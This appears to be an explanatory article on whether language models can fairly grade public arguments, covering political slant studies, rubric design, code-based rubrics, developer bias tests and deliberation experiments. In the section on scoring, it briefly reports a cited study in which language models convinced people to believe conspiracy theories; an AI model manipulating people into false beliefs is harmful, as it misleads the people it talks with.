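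The slant varies by developer. People in that study saw the second-strongest left-wing slant in the models of Elon Musk's company xAI, which advertises them as unbiased, and on average saw none in Google's. Other tests of xAI's model Grok have given conflicting results. According to *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), some evaluations place it with the left-leaning majority, while another found it to be the only right-leaning model of eight.

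A model's apparent politics also depend on what researchers ask it. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) gave 66 models an abstract Swiss questionnaire and had nine leading ones vote on 48 real Swiss referendums. The models leaned left on the questionnaire, but the referendum votes were mostly centrist, and a model's questionnaire position did not predict its votes. Two models voted No on 83% to 94% of the proposals, whether progressive or conservative. A grader with this bias would hurt anyone who proposed a change, including the campaign to close the high street.

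*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 43 models with American legislators, judges and voters. The models looked moderate overall because their strongly partisan positions on different topics cancelled out. The same model could be to the left of committed Democrats on one topic and to the right of committed Republicans on another. Even if a model's opinions did affect its grades, an overall label such as "left-leaning" would therefore be a poor guide to how it grades arguments about a specific topic, such as one particular street.

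Language models may not favour their own side when they grade arguments, just as a debate judge who opposes a bypass can still recognize a good case for building one. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), a model grader rated arguments as clearer, more relevant and better supported when the debating model was arguing against its own prior beliefs. This may be because a debating model works harder to support a claim it would not normally make.

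### Whether models grade the two sides alike

A direct test would have a model grade left-wing and right-wing arguments of equal quality on cogency, relevance and sufficiency. Very few such tests, if any, seem to have been published. Several studies come close, but each measures something slightly different.

An early study of political bias examined reward models, which score a language model's answers during training so that it learns to produce more of what scores well. Fulay and colleagues (2024) compiled TwinViews-13k, which pairs left-leaning and right-leaning claims on the same topic, according to *Mitigating Bias in RAG* (2025). Germani and Spitale report that this line of research found that some reward models favoured left-leaning content, even when they were trained on statements verified as true instead of on people's preferences. But a bare claim has no premises, so its score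 can't measure relevance or sufficiency. One claim in a pair may also fit the facts better than the other.

*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) studied how readily models adopt a user's view, which is different from how highly they grade the argument for it. Models were more receptive to left-leaning users, both in reconstructed online debates and in controlled experiments. Users' political orientation still mattered when the experiments varied their stance independently, so the positions being defended are less likely to explain the whole difference. Training the models on different political material could change the pattern considerably, which gives whoever chooses that material some control over it.

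In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten models, mostly small or inexpensive ones, the materials from four American studies. In one study, people had read arguments for and against oil drilling or the DREAM Act, an immigration bill, and rated how effective each was from 1 to 7, and the models did the same. The original researchers had made some of the arguments strong and others weak. Only o3-mini and Mistral Small 4 separated the two reasonably well on drilling, and only Gemini 2.0 Flash did on immigration. A model that can't tell strong arguments from weak ones is an unreliable grader even if it favours neither side.

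Another of the four studies came close to a matched test of context by keeping the arguments the same and changing only the surrounding information, such as which party supported the proposal. Several models' ratings of the identical arguments varied a good deal. The models' ratings also matched their opinions less closely than people's did, so one can't safely infer how a model will grade an argument from what it says about the policy. In the two studies that measured both, Kendall's tau between support for a policy and the advantage given to the arguments for it was 0.79 and 0.90 for people. For the models, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.77 in the first study and from 0.19 to 0.66 in the second.

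Unequal scores would not prove bias either. Suppose a model gives submissions in favour of closing the high street an average of 2.2 for sufficiency and those against it 1.8. Then

> gap in marks = gap in quality + bias

The 0.4 gap between the two sides' average marks could be due entirely to quality, if supporters attached sales figures from six towns while most opponents sent a one-line complaint. In that case, adjusting the marks until the averages matched would reward the side with less evidence. Equal averages can also be unfair, because a bias may hide a real difference in quality.

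The council could learn more by having a second grader mark the same submissions. Any real difference in quality is the same whoever grades them, so it cancels out when the council subtracts one grader's gap in marks from the other's. If a politically balanced panel of residents produces a gap of 0.1, the model favours closure by 0.3 points more than the panel does. This comparison doesn't show which of them is right, and it works only if both use the scale in a similar way. A model that exaggerates every difference in quality, as the stronger graders of debate speeches may do, would produce a wider gap without favouring either side.

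Mirrored arguments can remove most of the initial difference in quality between the two sides. Deans-Browne and Singmann used this approach with people, building left-wing and right-wing arguments from essentially the same sentences. For a model, one version might report that shop sales in an invented town rose by 10% after it closed its high street, and the other that they fell by 10%. The prompt would instruct the grader to take the premises as true and score only sufficiency, so that its beliefs about the usual effects of closures could not lower the mark for acceptability. Those beliefs might still affect how much further evidence it requires, so the test should include some topics where the known evidence favours the left and others where it favours the right. If one side still scored higher across a few hundred such pairs, differences in argument quality would no longer be a plausible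 explanation.

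## How the choice of rubric decides who scores well

A grader that passes the mirrored-argument test can still favour some people over others, because most of the marks in a rubric may be for things that one group finds easier to supply. Whoever sets the rubric chooses the criteria, their wording and weights, and what earns the top mark.

### Weights

Suppose an engineer and a shopkeeper both argue for closing the high street. The engineer submits a careful but dull analysis, and the shopkeeper gives a stirring speech with little evidence. Two councils use the same grader and receive the same marks for each argument, but they weight cogency, effectiveness and reasonableness differently.

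| Argument | Cogency | Effectiveness | Reasonableness | Total with weights 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | Total with weights 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.7 | 2.3 |

The gap between the two totals is

> A − B = 2 × (weight of cogency − weight of effectiveness)

so A wins whenever cogency carries more weight than effectiveness. A better grader would not help, because the councils already agree on every mark. They disagree about whether a public argument should mainly justify a decision or win people over.

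Adding up the marks without weights is also a choice. The Dagstuhl taxonomy has fourteen dimensions apart from overall quality. Four cover cogency and its parts, six cover effectiveness and its parts, and four cover reasonableness and its parts. If each part gets the same mark as its main dimension, A scores 4 × 3 + 6 × 1 + 4 × 2, or 26, and B scores 30. The shopkeeper scores higher because the taxonomy has more dimensions for effectiveness than for cogency.

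Weights can also enter through a change of scale. The DQI has no standard procedure for combining its categories, and their scales have different lengths. To compare it with their other codebooks, Shizgal and colleagues stretched every category to run from 1 to 4:

> rescaled score = 1 + 3 × (score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

Participation has only two codes, so one step is worth 3 points after rescaling. Level of justification has four codes, so a step is worth 1 point. A complaint about an interruption therefore lowers the score as much as dropping from two complete justifications to none. Bächtiger, Gerber and Fournier-Tombs (2022) pay special attention to such aggregation problems in their review of the index's development.

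A heavily weighted criterion may also have little effect on the ranking if most submissions get the same mark on it. The Dagstuhl experts gave about three-quarters of the posts the lowest mark for answering objections. If the council's submissions were similar, it could assign half the marks to that criterion and the other criteria would still decide most of the ranking.

The requirement for a criterion's top mark can matter as much as the criterion's weight. Liu's two coders disagreed widely on counterarguments because only one gave full credit for an implicit answer to an objection. A council that accepted implicit answers would give full credit to many more speakers than one that required an explicit rebuttal.

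If one argument scores at least as high as another on every criterion, no set of positive weights can rank it lower. The council could recalculate its ranking under several plausible sets of weights and report which places change. For A and B, residents would learn more from the separate marks than from either total.

### Wording

Two rubrics can use the same criteria and scale and still produce different marks. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) had five open-weight models grade three collections of student essays with two kinds of prompt. The short prompt gave only the scale and, where there were several criteria, their names. The long prompt added the full rubric text, which described what each mark required. The table shows how well the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, agreed with human marks, measured by quadratic weighted kappa,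 which penalizes large misses much more than small ones.

| Essays | What the model marked | Short prompt | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| American pupils (ASAP 2.0) | Overall quality | 0.533 | 0.601 |
| Learners of English (ELLIPSE) | Six criteria | 0.321 | 0.235 |
| Learners of English (DREsS) | Three criteria | 0.414 | 0.394 |

The full rubric helped all five models when they gave one overall mark. When they marked separate criteria, the short prompt did better in seven of ten comparisons and the full rubric in two, with one tie. Most of the short prompt's wins came from DREsS, and the models split evenly on ELLIPSE. Kucia and colleagues suggest that long descriptions impose many constraints at once and make a model stricter, but they did not test this explanation.

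Adding definitions to a prompt can make a grader either harsher or more lenient, and this change in strictness matters more than the agreement figures for anyone who needs to pass a threshold. Llama 3.1 70B marked the cohesion of the ELLIPSE essays 0.12 points below the human marks on a five-point scale with the short prompt, and 0.55 points below with the full rubric. For the American pupils, the full rubric raised the model's marks from 0.39 points below the human marks to 0.05 below.

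The rubric's tone may also affect scores. In *The Effect of Rubric Language on Essay Scoring Accuracy in LLMs*, Pol and Xie (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o score ten American history essays from 0 to 6, using the official rubric, an affirming version and a version that dwelt on deficiencies. Examiners had already graded the essays. On average, the models scored about 0.2 points higher than the examiners with the affirming version and 1.2 points lower with the negative one. With the official rubric, they matched the examiners' scores exactly about 74% of the time, more often than with either rewrite.

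Ten essays are too few to estimate the size of the effect. Pol and Xie used a similarity program to check that their reworded rubrics kept the original meaning, but such programs can miss a change in the standard. "Earns the point if the essay uses evidence" and "loses the point if the evidence is inadequate" use similar words, but a human examiner might also grade a borderline essay more harshly under the second. No examiners marked the essays with the reworded rubrics, so the study cannot show that models are more sensitive to tone than people are.

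Reordering the criteria can also change the distribution of scores, according to work by Stureborg and colleagues cited in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025).

### A rubric written as code

A rubric in ordinary language leaves the grader to decide what "sufficient" or "clear" means in each case. *ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) removes that discretion by having language models translate each criterion into a short program. The programs then score arguments without a language model, so scoring is fast and repeatable. They also show what a grader might count as a sign of quality.

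GPT-5.5 wrote one program for each of the fourteen Dagstuhl dimensions, and the total adds them up equally. Its program for cogency awards up to ten points, mostly for particular words and phrases:

| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| At least 40 words | +1 |
| A word that signals a conclusion, such as "therefore" or "should" | +2, or −2 if there is none |
| Words that signal premises, such as "because", "data" or "study" | +2 for two or more, +1 for one, −1.5 for none |
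| Words that link reasons to conclusions, such as "because" or "thus" | +2 for two or more, +1 for one |
| A word that suggests evidence, such as "study" or "percent" | +1 |
| A word that suggests an objection, such as "however" or "but" | +1 |
| Enough words in common with the question | +1, or −2 if there are too few |
| Signs of circular reasoning, such as repeated use of "because" | −2 |

Adding the sentence "However, no study supports this, and therefore we are guessing" to the original high-street argument weakens the argument but raises its cogency score by four points. "However" adds a point for considering an objection. "Study" adds one point for evidence and another for a second premise. "Therefore" adds a point for a second link between reasons and conclusion.

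Programs of this kind nevertheless did well on 94 test cases from the Dagstuhl corpus, each pairing a better argument with a worse one. GPT-5.5's programs gave the better argument the higher score in 81% of cases. The best set, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote with access to text-analysis tools, did so in 91%. When GPT-5.5 read the arguments itself without a rubric, it did so in 90%, or about one case fewer.

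Good arguments in this corpus probably tend to be longer and use more words like "because", so a program can often pick the better of two without understanding either. This method would stop working once writers knew the rules. Dhole and colleagues acknowledge that people could game the programs and that the models may have memorized some of the test data.

They conclude that code often matches or beats a rubric in ordinary language, but the result depends on how the model grader had to answer. In the main comparison, Qwen3-30B answered yes or no to each criterion and chose correctly in 76% of cases. A smaller model, Qwen3-14B, chose correctly in 65% of cases with yes-or-no answers and 90% when it gave marks from 1 to 10. Ties counted as failures, and there were 17 with yes-or-no answers but only 1 with the finer scale, which could explain up to two-thirds of the improvement. With marks from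 1 to 10, the ordinary-language rubric did about as well as the best code.

The code is at least easier to challenge than a language model. A market trader who loses points for writing fewer than 40 words can find the line responsible and object to it. If a language model also marks down short arguments, the trader sees only a low mark for cogency.

### Testimony and the demand for calm reasons

The political theorists Iris Marion Young and Lynn Sanders objected to standards of this kind long before language models could apply them. In "Against Deliberation" (1997), which Peter Levine quotes in a post about his civic studies course, Sanders describes deliberation as a demand for talk that is "rational, contained, and oriented to a shared problem". Citizens who already talk like this appear to be better democrats than people who speak with passion or for a particular interest, before anyone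 has considered what either group wants.

Young traced part of the problem to norms of deliberation that tend falsely to "identify objectivity with calm and absence of emotional expression", in a passage that appears in Internet: Knowledge and Community's *Deliberation as dispassionate and disembodied*. According to Scudder (2015), Young and Sanders both conclude that allowing only rational argument favours those who already hold power, including white men, over groups that rely more on emotional speech or rhetoric. Deveaux (2016) adds that some Aboriginal peoples and cultural minorities feel alienated when expected to translate their claims into impartial reasons.

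The objection also applies to rewards for appealing to the common good. Young's *Social Difference as a Political Resource* describes an ideal of deliberation in which citizens set aside local loyalties and affiliations and look for what they have in common. The DQI's codes for the content of a justification reflect a similar ideal. A planner who says that closure would benefit the whole town gets a code for the common good, while a trader who says it would ruin one row of shops gets the code for group interests. Yet the trader may be the only person who knows those shops are in danger.

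Suppose a resident tells the meeting:

> I use a wheelchair. When they shut the street for the Christmas fair, I waited at the barrier for forty minutes and went home without my prescription.

Coders using the original DQI would skip this speech because it contains no demand. GPT-5.5's program for cogency would take off two points for the missing conclusion. It would credit the speech with a premise, but only because it searches for the letters "as" and finds them in "Christmas".

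A careful grader could treat the resident more fairly while still using Johnson and Blair's criteria. The principle of charity lets the grader supply the unstated conclusion that closure would cut some people off from the chemist. One person's experience is weak evidence of how many people would have this problem, but it is enough to refute a claim that nobody would. So some of the unfairness comes from crude versions of the criteria, and a better rubric could remove it. A better rubric would not answer Sanders's further point that some people "might be ignored no matter how good their reasons are", since the council could still ignore the resident's testimony if it scored highly.

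Levine accepts that demands for reasons can favour the privileged, who are good at giving them or can hire lawyers to do it, but replies that powerful people also try to avoid giving any. Ordinary people have a long tradition of demanding something better than the autocrat's "Because I said so." If a rubric gave no credit for justification, a council leader could announce the closure without explaining it and without losing marks.

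Researchers have also changed the indices. The wiki page *Bachtiger 2009 Discourse Quality Index* describes a revision that takes account of storytelling, and quotes Polletta and Lee, who found the ambiguity of stories to be "a surprising deliberative resource for people with marginalized points of view". Romberg and colleagues' taxonomy defines deliberative norms to include testimony, narratives and emotional talk as well as rational argument.

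These changes do not always help the people they are meant for. *Storytelling (Online Discussions/Discussion Quality)* describes a study of 1,176 online comments and 381 letters to German local newspapers about the renaming of streets and squares. The study recorded whether writers used personal stories or experiences, but it followed the DQI and included only contributions that contained a demand, so it would still have left out the wheelchair user's testimony. And if an index only records whether a story is present, a campaign group can raise its scores by adding an anecdote to every submission.

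Instructions to the people who write arguments for a corpus can exclude testimony before anyone applies a rubric. *Investigating Subjective Factors of Argument Strength* (Quensel, Falk and Lapesa, 2025) examines an IBM collection of about 5,300 short arguments, whose contributors were advised to keep them impersonal to protect privacy. The researchers' classifier found stories in only 0.8% of the arguments, or about 40. A grader's agreement with IBM's quality ratings is therefore almost no evidence of how it treats testimony. Quensel and colleagues also found that storytelling had contrasting effects on those ratings and on success at changing minds on ChangeMyView. Whether a story helps its author therefore depends partly on whether the person setting the rubric wants arguments that suit a debate speech or arguments that persuade one person.

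### Which premises are believable

A mark for acceptability depends partly on the grader's factual and moral beliefs, even if the rubric-setter never mentions them.

How much this matters depends on how the rubric combines the marks. Suppose an argument gets a 3 for relevance and a 3 for sufficiency, but the grader doubts its premise and gives it a 1 for acceptability. If cogency is the average of the three, the argument gets 2.3. Johnson and Blair's test requires all three conditions, so a stricter rubric would use the lowest mark and give it a 1. The grader's doubt lowers the score by 0.7 points under the averaging rule and by 2 points under the stricter one.

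Telling the grader to assume that all premises are true, as in the mirrored-argument test, would avoid this penalty, but in a consultation it would let people gain marks with invented figures. GPT-5.5's program for acceptability has a similar weakness. It gives up to three points for words that suggest evidence and one point for including a number, but it cannot check whether the number is right.

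A rubric could also accept only premises backed by official statistics or published research. This would reduce the influence of the grader's own beliefs, but it would make the choice of sources more important and give little weight to the wheelchair user's experience.

Moral premises are harder to grade because figures can't confirm them. One resident may argue that drivers have no right to fill a shopping street with fumes, and another that people have a right to drive to the shops. In Romberg and colleagues' taxonomy, solid support for an argument can come from verifiable facts or from "a shared understanding of moral or normative behavior". In 1850, a grader that relied on shared understanding would have marked down many arguments for women's suffrage, because most people rejected the premise that women should have an equal say in government. A grader that accepted every moral premise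 would avoid this problem, but it would also have to accept the premises of the suffragists' opponents.

For a consultation, it would be safer to separate these tasks. The model could assume the premises are true, score relevance and sufficiency, and list the factual premises for people to check. The council would then have to defend its moral judgements openly, because a mark for acceptability would no longer hide them.

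### Developers' tests of political even-handedness

AI developers face the same choices when they test their models for political bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) and Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) came out within five weeks of each other. Both companies used one of their own models as the main grader, but they defined bias differently.

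| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What the grader judges | Mainly pairs of answers to opposing requests | Single answers |
| Test set | 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics | About 500 prompts on 100 topics, each with five political slants |
| Criteria | Equal help for both sides; acknowledgement of opposing views; refusals | Dismissing the user's view; amplifying the user's slant; expressing political opinions as the model's own; one-sided coverage; unjustified refusals |
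| Main grader | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 thinking |
| Main measure | Share of pairs that are even-handed | Bias from 0 to 1, where lower is better |

Suppose one user angrily asks a chatbot to argue for closing the high street, another angrily asks it to argue against, and the chatbot writes each an equally furious speech. The pair would probably count as even-handed under Anthropic's main criterion. According to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the grader compares the evidence and persuasiveness of such arguments, and persuasiveness includes "emotional resonance". Under OpenAI's rubric, both speeches might lose marks for amplifying each user's slant.

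Both rubrics also require the grader to judge what is believable. OpenAI penalizes one-sided coverage only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", so its grader must decide which viewpoints are legitimate. Some of Anthropic's prompts request research that supports a position. If nine studies out of ten found that closures helped shops, an accurate model could offer more evidence for one side, and the grader might judge its answers uneven. Anthropic lists accuracy among the qualities of a good explanation, but a pair passes only if the grader finds both answers similarly helpful. None of OpenAI's five criteria measures accuracy directly.

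The choice of main criterion affects which model looks best. Fortune (2025) compared the companies' models by their even-handedness scores in Anthropic's test, where Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 97% and Llama 4 last with 66%. On acknowledging opposing views, however, Llama 4 scored 31%, ahead of Gemini. A high score on that criterion is not clearly good, because the score counts answers that Anthropic's grader rates 4 or 5 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means that hedging makes the answer's position hard to find.

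Both companies are fairly open about these limits. Anthropic acknowledges that other measures of political bias might give quite different results, and that adding criteria would make it harder for any model to pass. OpenAI reports that even the reference answers it wrote to illustrate the objectivity it wants do not get a perfect score.

A grader using a published rubric still has to decide some of the weighting. When Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample with the same rubric as Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two models agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.55. If both figures describe the same judgements, the graders would have agreed about 82% of the time by chance, because most pairs passed.

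The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* describes some of the disagreements between Claude and GPT-5 as graders. Their results differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did little more than call the issue complex. It also passed some pairs in which both answers were useful but one was clearer, better supported or more persuasive. Claude graded these pairs as failures. Anthropic suggests that Claude puts more weight on whether the two answers match in substance and presentation. The rubric lists the qualities to compare but sets no threshold for how large a difference should fail a pair, so each grader applied its own.

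Andrew Hall, a political economist at the Stanford Graduate School of Business, proposes instead judging models by the slant that users perceive. The survey described earlier found that users perceive a clear left slant in xAI's models but not, on average, in Google's. In Anthropic's test, xAI's Grok 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were one percentage point apart. The two studies may have used different versions of the models, but their results could differ even for the same version, because two answers can be equally helpful to both sides and still use language that readers associate with one of them.

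## Whether scoring and feedback improve public discussion

Even if the council finds an impartial grader and a rubric that most residents accept, the grades are worth having only if they improve something, such as what people write, read or come to believe.

### The case for scoring

Social media platforms already rank posts by criteria other than the quality of their arguments. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, explain that platforms choose posts largely by predicting which ones will attract views, clicks and watch time. They cite research in which posts drew more engagement when they were sensational, moralizing, toxic or hostile to the other political side. Bonk (2026), in *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, reports a similar finding about posts meant to provoke anger.

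Evidence that this kind of ranking changes people's politics is weaker. Stray and colleagues describe large experiments on Facebook and Instagram that brought back chronological feeds, limited reshares or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarization. A better ranking could still help people find good arguments, but it may not change their attitudes much.

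Human moderators also can't read everything. Social Media Today quotes Elon Musk, who owns X, as saying that the site gets more than 100 million posts and videos a day. A moderator who spent ten seconds on each would get through 2,880 in an eight-hour day, so X would need about 35,000 moderators working without a break. A model can read that much, and it can comment on a draft within seconds, while the writer can still change it. A market trader probably doesn't have colleagues who comment on drafts, though a consultant may.

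The research organization Forethought argues more broadly, in *AI tools for collective epistemics*, that if people could more easily track what is trustworthy, public debate might settle into an equilibrium that rewards honesty. Its proposals include tools that highlight rhetoric in a text, track how reliable sources have been and evaluate "epistemic virtue". These proposals, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2026) published as *Design sketches for a more sensible world*, are designs rather than trials. When a reader asked whether people would trust the models not to be subtly biased, Forethought agreed that trust was important and said that a lack of it might still hold back some applications.

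Other groups want models to play a smaller part. Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online discussion, argues in *Facilitation in the AI Era* for tools that support human facilitators and draw on their practical expertise. DemocracyNext warns in *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?* that technological shortcuts could weaken people's ability to deliberate.

These proposals aim at different kinds of improvement, and one can happen without the others. Suppose the writer of the high-street argument adds a year of sales figures after a model's feedback that it needs evidence. The text deserves a higher mark, but readers are better informed only if they take in the figures and the figures are correct. Some readers may change their minds, but whether their new belief is truer depends on what closing the street would actually do. If the figures were invented, the argument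 could still get a higher mark and persuade readers while leaving them worse informed.

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* cites experiments by Costello and colleagues (2024) in which conversations with language models durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and later ones (2026) in which models convinced people to believe them. If success were measured by how many people changed their minds, both results would count as successes.

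### Private help for writers

*Improving Group Deliberation* tested whether a chatbot could prepare people for a discussion. The researchers put 1,173 Americans into groups of three, and each group discussed by text one of three policies, such as police use of live facial recognition in public. Before the discussion, everyone spent seven minutes on one of three activities. Some talked with a chatbot built on Google's Gemma 4, which asked about their views, knowledge and assumptions, and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

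The groups that had talked with the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on the Discourse Quality Index than those that had watched the video, and 0.27 higher than those that had written alone. About 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group, compared with the 50% expected if the chatbot had no effect. The gain over the video groups was 0.23 points per message, on an index where six of the seven categories can together contribute up to 13 points. Justification, compromise and respect for counterarguments all seemed to improve, but none of these gains over the video groups was statistically clear on its own.

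The gain was 0.38 standard deviations in groups whose members disagreed at the start, compared with 0.04 in the 88 groups without opposing views. However, the margin of error for the 88 groups was wide enough to include a gain as large as the overall one, so the difference may be due to chance.

The chatbot asked questions and gave no marks, so the experiment is evidence that a few minutes of questioning can help people prepare, but not that grading their arguments would.

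The researchers also found that people's opinions moved from start to finish by an average of 0.73 points on a seven-point scale in the chatbot groups, 0.76 after writing and 0.79 after the video. The chatbot mainly affected when opinions changed. During the seven minutes of preparation, 30% of the people who talked with it changed their rating of the policy, compared with 17% of those who watched the video, who then moved more during the discussion. The researchers take this as a sign that the chatbot did not steer people. It is some reassurance, but groups can move equally far towards different opinions, so the researchers also compared the direction of the changes, which did not differ between the conditions.

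Before the discussion, people who had talked with the chatbot rated their understanding of the other side's reasons 0.16 standard deviations higher than people who had watched the video did. After the discussion, this difference was no longer statistically clear. The survey asked people how well they understood the policy, which is a poor substitute for testing what they knew. People who had written alone rated their understanding lower than the others did, possibly because writing had exposed gaps in it. Such a drop in confidence can be a step towards being better informed.

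Argyle and colleagues (2023), in *AI Chat Assistants can Improve Conversations about Divisive Topics*, tested help with wording instead. They paired political opponents in live online chats and gave one partner an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The assistant offered three rephrasings of that person's first message of more than four words, and did the same at every other turn after that. The person could accept one, edit it or send the original.

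The assistant was supposed to leave a message's position and policy content unchanged. The researchers predicted that people in the assisted chats would feel better understood and be readier to acknowledge the other side's perspective, but that their policy attitudes would not change. Such an improvement is worth having, and participants are good judges of whether they felt understood. But an assistant that keeps the content the same can't add the evidence missing from the high-street argument, so at best it makes a weak argument easier to listen to.

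A third experiment came closer to giving feedback on reasoning. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), people argued with a chatbot that played an outspoken acquaintance at a party. In some conversations it tried to win, and in others it looked for common ground. At the end it commented on the merits of the person's arguments and gave them something to reflect on. The comments followed a conversation with a median length of 16 minutes, so a comparison with people who only did a writing task can't separate the effect of the feedback from that of the conversation.

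None of these three experiments gave people marks for relevance or sufficiency and then checked whether their next argument was better. Such a trial should include a later argument written without the model, because a resident who accepts a chatbot's improved sentence has a better submission but may be no better at spotting a missing reason next time. The people who talked with the Gemma chatbot did have to argue without it, but only a few minutes later.

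### When one model both coaches and grades

In *Improving Group Deliberation*, the model that asked people questions before the discussion, gemma-4-31b-it, also graded what they wrote during it. This makes the main result partly circular. If talking with Gemma leads people to write a little more like Gemma, and Gemma prefers that style, scores will rise even if the arguments are no better:

> measured gain = gain in quality + gain in other features the grader rewards

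Suppose Gemma gives an extra half-point to messages that contain a phrase such as "I see both sides". If the chatbot's questions raised the share of messages with such a phrase by 46 percentage points, the average score would rise by 0.46 × 0.5 = 0.23 points, the entire measured gain. There is no evidence that this happened, but Gemma's scores alone can't rule it out.

To check the scores, the researchers had another Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, score every message with the same instructions. The two models' average scores for the groups correlated at 0.88, so the scores do not depend on one model's quirks, though they could still reflect quirks that both models share, as the shared errors of Kohli's nine models suggest.

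Second, three people scored each of 108 messages. Their combined scores correlated with Gemma's at 0.70 for the total and 0.74 for level of justification, but at 0.49 for respect for counterarguments and 0.05 for respect for groups. The last figure may be low mainly because most messages got the same mark, as in Ann and Ben's weak batch. A correlation of 0.70 is good for this kind of task. It means the human scores account for about half the variation in Gemma's (0.70² = 0.49). The rest is noise in the human or model scores, or the effect of something that raises Gemma's scores but not people's.

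The 108 messages are too few to show whether people would also have given the chatbot groups higher scores, which is the most important question. The messages came from 36 groups, 12 for each kind of preparation, so the standard error of the difference between two kinds is about √(1/12 + 1/12), or 0.41 standard deviations. That is larger than the 0.31 difference the researchers were trying to confirm. A firm check would need people to score messages from most of the 391 groups without knowing how each group had prepared.

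The evaluation is also circular in another way, because the chatbot coached people on what the index rewards. It asked them to consider how an opponent might reason, and the index gives points for acknowledging counterarguments. Using a different judge would not fix this. Such coaching is reasonable if the index rewards what a good discussion needs, but a higher score then shows that people followed the coaching. A separate measure, such as a test of what they learned, is needed to show that the discussion benefited them.

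Ranking systems have a simpler version of the problem. If a website sorts comments by a model's score for reasoning and shows only the top ten, the average score of the displayed comments will rise. The sorting alone causes this rise, so the website would have to ask or test its readers to learn whether they benefited.

### Ranking comments by their qualities

Jigsaw's Perspective, the best-known service for scoring comments, began in 2017 as a way to detect toxic ones. According to OODA Loop, The New York Times announced that year that Perspective would let it open comments on most of its articles, and by 2021 the service was handling about 500 million requests a day. A toxicity score can keep insults off a page, but it does not measure argument quality, since a polite comment may be irrelevant to the issue.

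Jigsaw later added experimental scores for qualities it wanted to encourage, including reasoning, curiosity and compassion. Three of its researchers tested rankings based on such scores with 460 American news readers (Saltz, Jalan and Acosta, 2024, *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity*). Each reader saw ten comments on a New York Times opinion piece and ten on a restaurant guide, in a mock-up of a phone screen. One group saw the comments in the website's own order. The other groups saw the ten that scored highest for constructiveness, curiosity or personal stories. The table gives average ratings for the opinion piece, which had 1,317 comments.

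| What readers rated | Website's order | Ranked by curiosity | Ranked by constructiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely hostility to newcomers | 4.53 | 4.16 | 4.14 |
| Informativeness | 2.13 | 2.65 | 2.69 |
| Trustworthiness | 1.89 | 2.33 | 2.35 |
| Interest | 2.21 | 2.59 | 2.63 |

Ranking comments by constructiveness made them seem more informative to readers by a little over half a standard deviation, which is a large effect for a change in the order of comments. Nobody tested what readers had learned, and a confident comment with a false statistic could seem very informative. Readers were also no more likely to say they would come back.

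The results also don't isolate the effect of reasoning. Jigsaw defined a constructive comment as one that makes specific or well-reasoned points "without disrespect or provocation", so part of the effect may come from politeness. The constructive comments were also usually longer, which some readers found "a little exhausting". Personal stories made no clear difference for the opinion piece but made the restaurant comments seem more informative, so a website might need a different ranking for each kind of article.

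Stray and colleagues ran a much more realistic test. They had 9,386 people install a browser extension that changed what they saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 American presidential election. The researchers assigned people at random to one of five new rankings or to the platforms' usual one. Two of the new rankings used Perspective. The first moved posts up according to their average score on the encouraged qualities. The second also moved toxic posts down:

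> ranking score = average of encouraged qualities − average of discouraged qualities

The discouraged qualities included insults, attacks on people's identity and moral outrage. Because the formula uses averages, a well-reasoned post can rank below a more compassionate one with little reasoning. Suppose the only encouraged qualities are reasoning, curiosity and compassion, and neither of two posts is toxic. The first post scores 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 on those qualities, and the second scores 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9. The second ranks higher because it averages 0.6 and the first averages 0.5.

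The other three rankings added news from credible sources, posts that challenge political stereotypes, or posts that a model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value. Across all five rankings, hostility towards the other party fell by 0.027 standard deviations. On a scale from 0 to 100, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party shrank by about 1.5 points. That is small, but Stray and colleagues note that the gap has grown by an average of 0.6 points a year over the past few decades.

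The researchers found no effect on people's empathy for the other side or their knowledge of the news, even though one of the five rankings was meant to increase that knowledge. People spent about 20 seconds more a day on X and slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit, so the new rankings did not drive them away. They reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

Of the two Perspective rankings, only the one that also moved toxic posts down had a statistically significant effect on hostility by itself. One result can pass the significance threshold while the other narrowly misses it, so this doesn't show that moving toxic posts down works and promoting reasoning doesn't. Neither ranking used the reasoning score alone, so the experiment doesn't isolate that score's effect. Jigsaw paid for part of these two tests, but the researchers had registered their main analysis in advance.

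Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking itself. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and people who write posts had no reason to adapt to it. If a platform used the ranking, writers would adapt, but they might do so by giving better reasons or only by learning which phrases score well.

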